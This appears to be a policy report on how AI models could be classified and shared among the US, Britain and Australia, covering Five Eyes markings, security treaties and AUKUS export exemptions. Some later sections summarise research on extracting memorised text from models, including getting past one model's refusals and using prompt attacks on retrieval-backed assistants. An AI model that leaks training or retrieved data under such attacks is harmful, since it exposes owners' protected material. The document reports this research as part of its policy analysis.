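In return, Silex can sell to the largest nuclear power industry in the world. It is entitled to royalties of at least 7% of Global Laser Enrichment's enrichment revenue. But the plant would be in Kentucky, and it is still unbuilt 25 years after the classification. Silex expects a decision on the plant's American licence in early 2027, according to its *Full Year Operational Update* (2026). Secrecy may have contributed to the delay, but laser enrichment is also difficult, and the price of enriched uranium has not always justified a new plant.

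### Urenco and the sealed centrifuge

Urenco's technology was secret before the company existed. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research on gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. In 1970 those two countries and Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, which led to the creation of Urenco. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest. Because it is mostly state-owned, Urenco is a less exact precedent for a private AI company than Silex is.

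A joint committee of the three governments supervises the technology, including its classification, security procedures and exports. Its decisions must be unanimous. Urenco therefore cannot decide by itself to license its centrifuges to a new country.

The three governments signed a further treaty with the United States in Washington in July 1992 to allow the technology to be brought to America, originally for a plant in Louisiana that was never built. The New Mexico plant opened in 2010. By then Urenco had moved the design and manufacture of centrifuges into a joint venture with the French company Areva, under the Treaty of Cardiff, which France and the original three governments signed in 2005. In 2011 those four governments and the United States signed another agreement in Paris to cover centrifuges from the joint venture.

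The arrangement in New Mexico is often called a black box because the joint venture supplies the centrifuges as closed units. Operators feed uranium gas in, take enriched and depleted gas out, and monitor pressures, temperatures and flows. They do not need to know how to make the rotor, the fast-spinning tube inside, and the knowledge of how to build the centrifuges stays with the Europeans. Centrifuges run for years without maintenance, so operators rarely have a reason to open one. American regulators can obtain the information they need to license and inspect the plant, and American law protects that information as Restricted Data even though the technology is European.

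These controls once failed seriously. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge programme. He saw classified designs, including some he was asked to help translate, so he did not need to break into a sealed machine. He took what he had learned to Pakistan, where it became the basis of a uranium bomb programme. The treaty was already in force, but it could not make up for the careless handling of an employee at a supplier.

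### Filing a secret patent abroad

Defence inventions outside the nuclear field can sometimes receive patent protection in several countries without becoming public. A patent office normally publishes the applications it receives, so a secrecy order in one country would be pointless if another country published the same invention. NATO members signed an agreement in Paris on 21 September 1960 to prevent this. If the government that receives the first application orders secrecy for defence reasons, the other members must keep the invention secret when the inventor applies to them.

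Suppose an engineer in Bristol invents a new radar. She applies first to the British patent office, which forbids publication. To apply in the United States as well, she must ask the British government, which may refuse. If it agrees, her application is sent through approved government channels with proof of the British order, and a patent attorney with a security clearance handles it in the United States. The United States then imposes its own secrecy, but may first require her to give up any claim to compensation for losses caused solely by that secrecy. She gets an American filing date, which protects her against later applicants, but no American patent until the secrecy ends. The United States ends it only at Britain's request, and Britain must give the other governments six weeks' notice before lifting its own order.

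The agreement would do little for AI. It covers only inventions for which someone has applied for a patent. Developers tend to keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets, and model weights are not an invention under patent law. The agreement also works in only one direction. If a London laboratory applied first in Britain and the British government saw no need for secrecy, the US government could not use the agreement to impose it there.

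### What a frontier AI company has in common with Silex and Urenco

Silex and Urenco have few places to guard. Silex works mainly at one site in Sydney and its licensee at one in North Carolina, with a second planned in Kentucky. Urenco has four enrichment plants and, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025*, just over 2,700 employees. An AI developer might also have few places to guard while training a model, since training happens in a small number of very large data centres. But once the model is on sale, copies of the weights run wherever the company needs computing capacity. Researchers can also work on the recipe from almost any office.

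Silex and Urenco both do some business in other elements, but almost all customers for enriched uranium are in the nuclear power industry, and they do not need to know the secret. A power company can use uranium from a SILEX plant without learning anything about the lasers, because enriched uranium is the same however it is made. An AI model's answers reveal more about the model, and a customer with a large collection of them can use them to train another model. AI companies already sell access to models without handing over the weights, which is a kind of black box, but their customers include businesses in every industry and members of the public, and a government could not give them all clearances.

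Timing may matter even more. When the two governments classified SILEX technology, it had no paying customers for its uranium, so nobody lost a service. The governments also had twenty months between signing the agreement and announcing the classification. A frontier model could have millions of users within days of its launch, and officials might discover its most dangerous abilities only then. An AI company would have much more reason than Silex to challenge classification in court.

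Classification guides would be worth copying, though writing one for AI would be hard. For SILEX, officials could draw on decades of experience deciding which facts about enrichment help someone build a bomb. An AI guide might leave a model's existence and general test scores unclassified but classify certain training methods and detailed results on cyber attacks. But the same training method may make a model better at both hacking and helping with homework, and outside researchers may publish it while officials are still debating whether to classify it. The guide would need frequent revision by people who understand current research, many of whom work for the companies it would restrict.

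The most important difference is that AI companies are not covered by a similar treaty or law. Australia already had a safeguards statute, a specialist regulator and a permit system when the United States classified SILEX. None of the three sharing arrangements gives an allied government a comparable power to license possession of a frontier model's training recipe. Until an ally created such a power, a US declaration that the recipe was secret would bind the company's American operations much more firmly than its researchers at home. This is a practical problem because Google DeepMind is based in London.

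## Five Eyes release rules and models trained on shared secrets

Most of what the United States shares with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand is ordinary classified information unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and assessments of foreign armies. If an American agency owned a classified AI model, it would release the model to allies under the rules for this kind of information. Officials wrote those rules for documents. The rules can be extended to a finished model that one country made from its own data, but they work badly for a model trained on secrets from several countries.

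### The 1946 agreement and its exceptions

The United States and Britain signed the UKUSA Agreement in March 1946. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the US National Security Agency's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The agreement covers only intelligence from intercepted communications. The partners share other intelligence under separate arrangements, many of them bilateral.

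Each partner promised to hand over its communications intelligence routinely, without waiting for a request, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The exchange includes intercepted traffic, broken codes, translations and studies of how foreign communications are organised. A partner may exclude work only if the other agrees, and both promised to keep exceptions to a minimum. A separate, looser clause lets a partner withhold methods and techniques when its special interests require, as long as it notifies the other.

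If the NSA used an AI model to translate intercepted messages, the translations would be products, which it has promised to share. The model itself looks more like a method, so the NSA could probably withhold it as long as it told its British counterpart, GCHQ, that it was doing so.

In NSA's *Appendices A-G to British-U.S. CI Agreement* (1946), the partners also agreed to protect what they received according to a common set of basic rules. Each country could word its security regulations differently, but had to refer them to the other to confirm that they followed those rules.

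### Release markings and originator control

An American report marked REL TO USA, AUS, GBR may go to Australia and Britain but not to Canada or New Zealand, the other two Five Eyes members. The marking at the top of a report may name only countries that can see every paragraph, so one NOFORN paragraph makes the whole report NOFORN. To avoid this, American authors often put the sensitive paragraphs in an annex, or write a shorter version for allies below a line where the page can be torn off.

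British markings include UK EYES ONLY, UK/US EYES ONLY and FIVE EYES ONLY, which officials may apply only to Secret and Top Secret material. According to the UK government (2024), UK EYES ONLY restricts access by nationality rather than clearance. A French engineer at a British defence company could not read a report with this marking, whatever her clearance, unless its originator consented.

Australia has a similar marking, AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only), which is strictly for Australian citizens, according to *Security Clearances for Non Australian Citizens* (2024) by the national vetting agency, AGSVA. A looser marking, Australian Government Access Only, allows some exceptions. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy amendment* lets Australia's intelligence agencies and Department of Defence share material with this marking with Five Eyes staff who are on exchange or a long posting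 with them.

Originator control applies in all these systems. An Australian agency that wants to show AUSTEO material to a British colleague must ask whoever produced it. The originator can change the marking or remove the sensitive parts, but the agency that holds the copy cannot do so by itself.

### How American officials decide what to release

American officials follow one policy for sharing intelligence and another for sharing military information. The intelligence policy is set out in *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a 2013 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The government did not publish it until October 2015, according to *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2015). Officials may share intelligence only if they can identify a benefit to the United States. The sharing should have a specific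 purpose and should generally be limited in duration.

They must also judge that the recipient will probably protect the intelligence and not use it against American interests. In exceptional cases they may share it with a government whose security is inadequate, if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a leak. The originating agency should normally answer a routine request within seven working days, and must explain a refusal in writing. The director of national intelligence settles disputes between agencies. Only government officials can make these decisions, so a contractor that built a classified model could not release it to an ally.

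The directive distinguishes disclosure, in which the foreign recipient sees or hears the intelligence but does not keep a copy, from release, in which the recipient keeps one. Letting foreign testers use a model under supervision on American machines would count as disclosure, as long as they did not take its answers home. Handing over the weights would be a release. An official could therefore let a British agency use a model without deciding whether to release it to Britain.

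ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* also bars the recipient from passing the intelligence on, or using it for a new purpose, without the originating agency's approval. American officials may not share intelligence they obtained from another government, or through joint work with it, without that government's consent. In most cases, they also need the director's approval to share intelligence about the recipient's own country. A model trained on a large archive of American intelligence reports would probably have learned from some about Britain, and officials releasing it to Britain could not easily find out what it might repeat.

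The National Disclosure Policy governs the release of military information. DSCA's *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information* defines it as the common criteria and procedures for all US agencies, and the US Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) explains how the Pentagon applies it. The United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth, and officials may release only what the stated purpose requires. If the purpose is to sell a weapon, they may release what the buyer needs to operate and maintain it, but must withhold research data and production know-how. By analogy, an ally that needed to use a model could expect access to it and a manual, but not the training recipe.

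Three of the directive's other rules would affect AI. Officials may not release a private company's trade secrets without the owner's consent unless legislation authorises it, so the Pentagon could not share a commercial developer's weights on its own authority. Officials must also arrange for allies to test classified equipment at an American site or under similar American control, with narrow exceptions. Finally, they may not suggest to an ally that they will share something before the responsible official has approved it. This rule is meant to avoid false hopes, but it would also make it hard for American negotiators to offer Britain a model early in talks on a joint project.

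During actual or imminent hostilities, an American commander may share military information up to Top Secret with an allied force taking part in the fighting, but must report the disclosure afterward so that officials in Washington can set limits.

### Recognising another country's clearances

American officials will not release classified information to a foreigner until that person's government confirms in writing that he or she holds the necessary clearance. This confirmation is called a security assurance. Relying on an ally's vetting in this way is known as mutual recognition, and general security agreements between governments set the rules for it.

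The United States and Australia relied on three non-binding arrangements, two from 1950 and one from 1962, before signing a treaty in June 2002. The United States had asked for the treaty in 2000. According to a committee of the Australian Parliament, it requires each country to protect the other's secrets at least as strictly as its own at the corresponding level, and to give them only to people who have a clearance and need them for official work. Neither country may use the other's secrets for another purpose, pass them to a third party or lower their classification without consent.

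Australia then had a classification level called Restricted that the United States lacked, so American officials agreed to treat Australian Restricted information as Confidential. An Australian official told the committee that the two bureaucracies used different labels for much the same thing, though judging how much harm a leak would do was always somewhat subjective.

Enforcement depends largely on trust. The treaty provides for visits and exchanges of information about security, but there is no formal monitoring regime, and neither country can take a dispute to a court or tribunal. If Australia lost an American secret, it would have to tell the United States, investigate, and report what it had done in response, but any punishment would be up to Australia.

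Two provisions would be awkward to apply to AI. A country that destroys the other's secrets must ensure that no one can reconstruct them, and the duty to protect information continues after the treaty ends. A country could destroy every document it had received and still hold a model trained on them.

Britain and Australia have had a separate security arrangement for defence secrets since November 2018. In March 2024 they signed the *Agreement for Defence and Security Cooperation* (UK government, 2025), which was not yet in force when it went before the British Parliament. The agreement would apply the 2018 arrangement to their work on advanced technology, including AI. It does not authorise either government to disclose information covered by intellectual property rights without the owner's written permission.

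A general security agreement doesn't oblige anyone to share information, and countries can sometimes share it without one. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2026) has one annex on releasing information under such an agreement and another on releasing it without one.

### When partners have stopped sharing

The longest documented restriction within the Five Eyes began in February 1985, when New Zealand's government refused a visit by the American destroyer USS Buchanan. The United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and New Zealand would not admit it without an assurance that it carried none. Although the dispute did not concern how well New Zealand kept secrets, Washington cancelled joint exercises and cut off most of the military intelligence it had been sending. New Zealand remained in the signals intelligence partnership,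 but full intelligence cooperation did not resume until August 2009, according to American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published.

CBS News reported in August 2025 that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had imposed a narrower restriction. Her memo of 20 July made intelligence about the peace negotiations between Russia and Ukraine NOFORN, telling American agencies not to share it with foreign governments, including the other Five Eyes members. The memo did not appear to stop the sharing of military intelligence with Ukraine, or of information that American diplomats obtained by other means. CBS gave no end date for the restriction.

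Allies can withhold intelligence too. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had for more than a month stopped giving the United States information about boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean. American forces had begun to attack such boats, and British officials reportedly thought the attacks illegal and did not want to be complicit. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the story false, and the British government would not discuss intelligence matters. If CNN was right, Britain objected to how the United States used its intelligence, rather than to how well the United States protected it.

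A country that loses access to new reports keeps the old ones, which may remain useful for years, but the foreign users of Fable 5 lost the whole model at once. The British case would be harder to repeat with AI, because an ally that had contributed data to an American model could stop sending more but could not easily stop the model from using what it had already learned.

### Who controls what a model has learned

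Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, visited San Francisco around the start of September 2026 and said he wanted Anthropic to make Australia its second home. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, published on 21 September, discusses what would make an AI system Australian enough to count as sovereign.

The article imagines a defence model trained on years of AUSTEO intelligence. The original files are still easy to classify and control. But the model may be better than earlier systems at identifying an adversary's submarine or interpreting a satellite image. The article argues that the rules do not settle who controls that improvement, because an AUSTEO marking applies to secret information and not to the capabilities a model gains by learning from it.

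There may also be no single object to control. The Australian system might combine an American model, Australian data and servers, and regular updates from the American developer, which is subject to American law. Australia could negotiate full access to a model, only for the developer to replace it with a newer one six months later. The article compares this with the F-35 fighter, which depends on continual software updates. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce the data their F-35s need.

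The rules cover more than this argument suggests. The 2002 treaty protects anything *containing* classified information, and American secrets remain classified when someone puts them into a new form. An Australian official who believed that the weights contained AUSTEO intelligence could mark them AUSTEO, and she would have good reason to do so even if nobody could extract a sentence from them. If the model had learned from thousands of sonar recordings to tell two classes of submarine apart, anyone who used it could discover that Australia had this ability, which would be valuable information for an adversary.

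However, a marking only specifies who may have access. The governments would have to settle in a contract or treaty whether the American developer must update the model, whether it may apply lessons from the project elsewhere, and what happens to the model if Australia withdraws its data. The Lowy article is therefore right about control, and the difficulty grows when a second government contributes secrets.

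### Combining data with different markings

Under the release rule for documents, the countries that may see a whole report are those that may see every part of it. Officials could apply the same rule to a model by treating its weights as if they contained everything in the training data.

| Data used to train the model | Who may hold each part | Who may hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: US and UK; B: US and Australia | US only |
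| A and C | A: US and UK; C: all Five Eyes | US and UK |
| D and E | D: UK only; E: Australia only | Nobody |

In the first row, Britain may see only A, Australia may see only B, and the United States may see both. Each ally can therefore have some of the data but not the model trained on both. Adding data can never enlarge the group of countries that may hold the model, and one collection marked for narrow release can shrink it to a single country.

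Nobody should be able to make the model in the last row. Training it would require combining British and Australian data, and the markings forbid each country's engineers from seeing the other's data. A joint team might get round this by sending encrypted data to a sealed computer, but neither government could open the resulting file under its own rules.

The originators can solve the problem by consenting, but how many governments must consent depends on where the data came from. The United States could release the model to Britain on its own if both A and B were American reports, but it would also need Australia's consent if B came from Australia. The Pentagon's 1992 directive prohibits releasing "combined information" without the prior agreement of all parties, and a model built jointly under AUKUS would presumably count as combined information.

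Consenting to release a model is also harder than consenting to release a report. An Australian official can read a report and take out a source's name before agreeing to release it to Britain, but for a model the official has to judge every answer it might give to anyone allowed to use it.

### How much training text a model can reveal

Treating a model's weights as if they contained all the training data is a cautious approach that overstates the risk for most texts but is close to the truth for some. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models short passages from books and measured how likely they were to continue the text word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage (roughly 40 words) at least half the time.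 For the less famous novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.13%.

Commercial safeguards do not reliably stop models from reproducing their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its refusals. They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to get past refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before it refused to continue.

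Harry Potter is a poor stand-in for an intelligence report because it is copied and quoted all over the internet, so models train on the same sentences many times. A model would probably retain much less of a report that appeared once in a vast training set. But an agency that adapted a model to its own archive might train it on a small collection several times, and important facts recur across reports.

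These experiments also measure only exact or nearly exact wording, so a model that revealed where an agent worked by paraphrasing a report would score zero. The researchers could check their results against the published book. An ally who extracted a sentence from a classified model might not know if it was real, but a hostile service could check it against other intelligence. An official therefore could not safely conclude from a low extraction rate that the weights were unclassified.

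### Keeping secrets outside the weights

The least disruptive remedy is to keep the secrets out of the training data. The model learns from public data, and each country's reports stay in a searchable store, each with its own marking. When a British analyst asks a question, the system first excludes everything Britain may not see, then searches the rest and gives the relevant passages to the model. If Australia withdraws a report, an administrator deletes it from the store and the system can no longer retrieve it.

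Retrieval of this kind can make models much more accurate. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, gave models of between 8 and 70 billion parameters a large store of public text to search. Accuracy rose by a relative 10% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 33% on a harder version. The gains may not carry over to intelligence work, because the study used academic questions and public documents.

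The filtering has to happen before any text reaches the model, because a model cannot reliably withhold a passage it has been given. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, attacked customised versions of ChatGPT that drew on private files. With 100 questions they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book, word for word. If the British analyst's system had retrieved an Australian-only report and merely told the model not to mention it, the analyst might well have extracted it.

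A store also works much better for facts than for skills. A model can look up where a submarine was last seen, but it is less likely to learn to recognise the submarine's engine noise from a few retrieved examples, since that skill may require training on thousands of recordings. Using a store therefore avoids the Lowy problem mainly by giving up the kind of capability the article discusses.

### Separate modules for each country

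A country can keep a skill separate by training an add-on module and leaving the shared model unchanged. The usual method, LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights that change how the main model behaves. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues, 2025), from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, found that such modules could match full retraining on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the module's capacity.

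In the first row of the table, the United States could train one module on A and another on B. Britain could then have the shared model with module A, Australia could have it with module B, and the United States could use both. This improves on a single model that only the United States may hold.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, goes further and is designed to let data owners withdraw. Each owner starts with the same public model and trains its own module, called an expert, without sharing its data. The developers then combine the experts into one model that chooses which of them to use for each piece of text. If an owner leaves, its expert can be removed without retraining the rest.

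The largest version had 37 billion parameters. Across 31 tasks, it did 41% better on average than the public model alone, and about 10% better than earlier ways of combining separately trained models. Removing the expert trained on news lowered performance on news but barely changed other tasks. The researchers also tried to extract training text from the mathematics expert and recovered about 0.7%, so an expert would need the same marking as the data it was trained on.

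This design would let Australia withdraw its contribution if it could be sure its partners had deleted every copy of the expert. Withdrawal would not recall answers the expert had already helped produce, or remove what other models had learned from them.

Modules also do not solve the problem in the last row of the table. A British-only expert and an Australian-only expert could be stored in separate files, each with a lawful owner. But an answer that drew on both would combine British and Australian secrets, so neither country's analysts could read it unless the originators agreed. Separate modules confine the problem to answers that need both countries' data.

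### Removing what a model has learned

If the secrets are already in the weights, developers can try to remove them with further training, known as unlearning. The results so far are poor. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. They could not have learned the answers from the retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights.

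Recovery can even happen by accident. Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models still held an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. An ally's full model might pass an inspection, and the ally might then restore much of the deleted material by compressing the model to run on a smaller computer.

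Leaving the material out of the training data from the start works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, which is a weakness in a public model, but a model that draws on a store of classified documents needs this ability.

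Unlearning therefore falls well short of the 2002 treaty's standard that destruction must prevent reconstruction. If Australia withdrew its secrets from a model that the United States had trained on them directly, the only dependable way to comply would be to delete the weights and retrain from a version that had not been trained on the Australian data. The United States would need to have kept such a version and would have to pay for the training again.

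## What AUKUS covers in AI and what its export exemptions permit

Australia, Britain and the United States have exchanged AI models for narrow tasks, such as recognising vehicles from the air, in military trials under AUKUS Pillar II. Since September 2024 the three governments have also let approved organisations send one another many military items without an export licence, which makes it easier to share a model built for a weapon or a sonar. This exemption helps much less with sharing commercial frontier models, because they generally fall outside the rules for military items.

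### Trials and submarine detection

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory held the first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon, in Wiltshire. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to find and track military targets. The British government said engineers retrained models while the drones were in flight, and that the countries exchanged models. If an American model kept missing a particular tank, for instance, British engineers might retrain it on new images and send the improved version to an Australian drone.

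Later that year, in Australia, the partners attacked robotic vehicles with lasers, electronic interference and disruption to satellite positioning to test whether the vehicles could keep operating. In 2024 the partners took AI and autonomous systems to Project Convergence, a large American-led exercise. The public accounts describe what the systems did but not how often they were wrong, so they are better evidence that one country's models can run on another's machines than that the models are ready for combat.

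The work on submarines is closer to the classified sharing that a frontier model would require. In December 2023 the three defence ministers said their countries would run common AI algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A patrol aircraft that all three fly. The algorithms would process sound from each country's sonobuoys, floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. A British crew could then use data from an Australian buoy without separate software. The countries can do this without exchanging the recordings they used to train the algorithms.

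### The underwater drone project

In May 2026 the governments announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles. Shephard Media's *Five years on* notes that the project has funding and a delivery date, but the governments have not said publicly what will follow it.

Britain leads on three of the payloads, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. The first is a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from successive positions into a detailed picture of the seabed. The second is a sensor that a vehicle can leave in the water to detect and classify submarines. The third is a "non-kinetic effector", equipment that acts on a target without striking it. All three countries' vehicles should be able to carry these payloads from 2027.

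The Ministry published these details in October 2026, after a week of tests at the Maritime Big Play exercise in San Diego. British, Australian and American forces practised anti-submarine warfare, attack, resupply under threat and seabed operations. Britain led the anti-submarine part and brought thirteen uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets from six companies. Much of the effort went into common control software, so that one operator could direct vehicles from different countries.

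A month earlier, in British waters, Britain and the United States had fired a heavyweight torpedo of American and Australian design from Excalibur, a 12-metre underwater drone built in Plymouth. The test showed that the three countries can fit their equipment together, but neither the test nor the October announcement is evidence that anyone shared the weights of an advanced AI model.

### The September 2026 partnership

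Britain and the United States have also begun a military AI partnership without Australia. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 22 September 2026, announced the start of work between Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to develop AI and autonomous systems that work together, partly to protect sea lanes and airspace. The Pentagon has since renamed its office the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes will continue.

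The British government announced its taskforce in June 2026 with £100 million in funding. The taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces. Its official page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, lists its first priorities as intelligence analysis, making sense of information from many sources, military planning and autonomous vehicles. The page also names AISI as a related organisation, but this does not give the taskforce the access to unreleased American models that some developers grant AISI.

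The partnership has no published budget, timetable or list of projects, as Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) points out. The announcement also does not change any export rule, so each project will need its own legal basis for transfers between the UK and the US.

### Two sets of export rules

The United States has one set of export rules for military items and another for almost everything else. The State Department runs the first, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to everything on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department runs the second, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items with both civil and military uses and many ordinary goods. An item falls under the EAR if it is not under ITAR or another department's exclusive control, according to a State Department notice in the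 Federal Register (2025). Exporters can send many EAR items to most countries without a licence.

Besides hardware, ITAR controls "technical data", such as the information needed to design, operate or repair a weapon, and "defence services", which include helping a foreigner do those things. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, model weights may count as technical data if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled system, and a training set may count if it contains a weapon's performance limits or targeting settings. An American engineer who helps a British team improve a targeting model over a video call may be providing a defence service even if she sends no files.

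Whether ITAR covers software depends more on its military purpose than on how capable it is. A model that chooses targets for a drone would almost certainly come under ITAR even if it were small and crude, while a far more capable general model might not. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction determination.

### Who may use the AUKUS exemption

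Congress authorised an ITAR exemption for Australia and Britain in the defence act for 2024. The State Department created the exemption, section 126.7 of ITAR, through an interim rule (Federal Register, 2024) that took effect on 1 September 2024. The final rule (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 30 December 2025.

An exporter can use the exemption only if everyone in the transaction qualifies. American companies must be registered with the State Department and eligible for export licences. National government departments in all three countries qualify automatically, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists among the changes in the final rule. British and Australian companies must become authorised users, which involves signing a set of conditions and passing a review by their own government. If one subcontractor is not an authorised user, the whole transaction needs a licence or a different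 exemption.

The transfer must also be to or within the territory of the three countries. Companies complained that this did not help contractors supporting troops abroad, so the final rule added a second, narrower exemption. It lets a contractor working with the three countries' forces take equipment to a deployment elsewhere and bring it back, if the equipment first left the United States with a licence or other approval.

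Other conditions limit the value of a shipment and forbid using the exemption to set up foreign production of certain major weapons, because Congress has a legal right to review large arms sales. The exporter must tell recipients that American export law still applies. ITAR's general rules, rather than Section 126.7 itself, require anyone who uses an exemption to record what they sent, to whom, when and how, and to keep the records for five years.

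American export controls continue to apply after delivery. If a British company uses American technical data to make something new, the product stays under ITAR because of the conditions the company signed as an authorised user. The company may send the product to an authorised user in Australia under the exemption but would need American authorisation to send it to France. A British AI model trained on American sonar data could therefore stay under American control even if British engineers wrote all the code.

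### The Excluded Technology List

The exemption does not cover anything on the Excluded Technology List. Each entry names a part of the Munitions List and describes what is excluded within that part, so an exporter has to read both columns. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, a copy of the Excluded Technology List, begins with missile technology. Other entries cover some classified military electronics and some information about submersible vessels.

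The list excludes anti-tamper technology, which stops people from opening or copying a device, but the State Department says the exclusion does not cover protection already installed in the item it protects. If ITAR applied, an American company might therefore be able to send an authorised British user a sealed computer containing a model, but it would still need a licence to explain how the seal worked.

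Another entry excludes some expert help from the exemption. One company asked the State Department about an American firm that Australia's defence department might hire to advise on a classified intelligence system, using only information that Australia supplied. The State Department replied that classified services for such a system are excluded even if no American hardware or data is involved, because it also regulates the use of American expertise. It added that advice does not become a classified service merely because the adviser reads classified material. An AI consultant tuning an Australian system would have to work out whether the job counted as a classified service.

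Nobody in government checks each shipment beforehand. The exporter reads the list and decides whether the exemption applies, and may break the law if it gets this wrong. Under a licence, an official would normally catch the mistake before anything left the country.

### Extra conditions for classified items

The State Department confirms that companies may use the exemption for classified items, but the exemption removes only the need for an ITAR licence. American contractors must still follow the national rules on protecting classified material in industry, and British and Australian recipients must follow their own governments' security rules. The usual requirements for disclosure decisions and clearances still apply. The State Department also says that the exemption may cover unclassified information about American government encryption devices, but that exporters still need any approval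 the National Security Agency requires.

The exemption does not declassify anything, and no one has to use it. An American company can refuse to sell to an authorised British customer, and the Pentagon can refuse to release classified information that the company is willing to send.

A related exemption, section 126.18(e), covers employees with dual nationality. For example, an engineer with British and Canadian citizenship may receive classified items at an authorised British company without a separate licence, if her clearance is equivalent to the American Secret level or higher. One of the employee's nationalities must be British or Australian, so a colleague who is only French would need some other authorisation. This requirement could exclude a good part of the staff at an international AI laboratory.

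### The EAR change and the allies' laws

In April 2024 the Commerce Department removed most of its licence requirements for controlled items going to Australia and Britain, treating the two countries almost like Canada. It used the EAR's ordinary licensing rules and created no list of authorised users. Together, the two departments' changes freed a great deal of trade. Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*, a law firm's summary, says that the ITAR exemption alone covers most commercial defence trade among the three countries.

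Australia and Britain had to align their export controls with America's because Congress made the exemption conditional on comparable protection. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence, with exceptions, to supply controlled technology to foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the American deemed export rule. The Act also exempted most supplies to Britain and the United States. Britain issued an open general licence for AUKUS, which approves a class of exports in advance for companies that register and meet its conditions.

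Each country keeps its own list of excluded technology. A company that sends an American sonar model to Britain for improvement and then on to Australia must therefore check both the American and British lists. The State Department says the lists will never match perfectly, because each country builds on a different set of controls and must be able to revise its own.

### Complaints about the scheme

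Companies told the State Department that the excluded list was burdensome, that the process for becoming an authorised user was slow, and that British firms did not understand it. One warned that the entry on submersible vessels would disrupt both parts of AUKUS, the nuclear submarines and the Pillar II technology. Another said that AUKUS could not succeed without similar changes to Foreign Military Sales, the system through which the Pentagon sells weapons to other governments.

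The State Department kept the entry on submersible vessels, saying officials still needed to review exports of critical technology. It promised to review the whole list every year for the first five years, and said it had simplified the conditions for authorised users. It considered arms sales between governments outside the rule's scope. DLA Piper notes that the final rule did not amend the list to exempt more items.

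The best evidence on the length of the list comes from the State Department. Over three months, it compared licence requests for Australia and Britain with the excluded list, which would have made about 18% of them ineligible for the exemption. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, while the law allows 30 days for exports under agreements between governments and 45 for others. A company due to deliver sonar software next year can tolerate a delay of two or three weeks, but the delay would be more serious for engineers who send their partners a retrained model every few days.

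The remaining 82% of requests may not all have qualified for the exemption, since a recipient might not have been an authorised user or the shipment might have been worth too much. If the sample dates from after September 2024, it may support the complaint that companies make too little use of the scheme, because something other than the list kept most of these exporters from using it.

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users by December 2025, which the State Department cites as evidence that companies use the export exemption. But an organisation can join the list and never receive anything, and the department's notice does not include the number of transfers, their value, or how many of the organisations develop AI.

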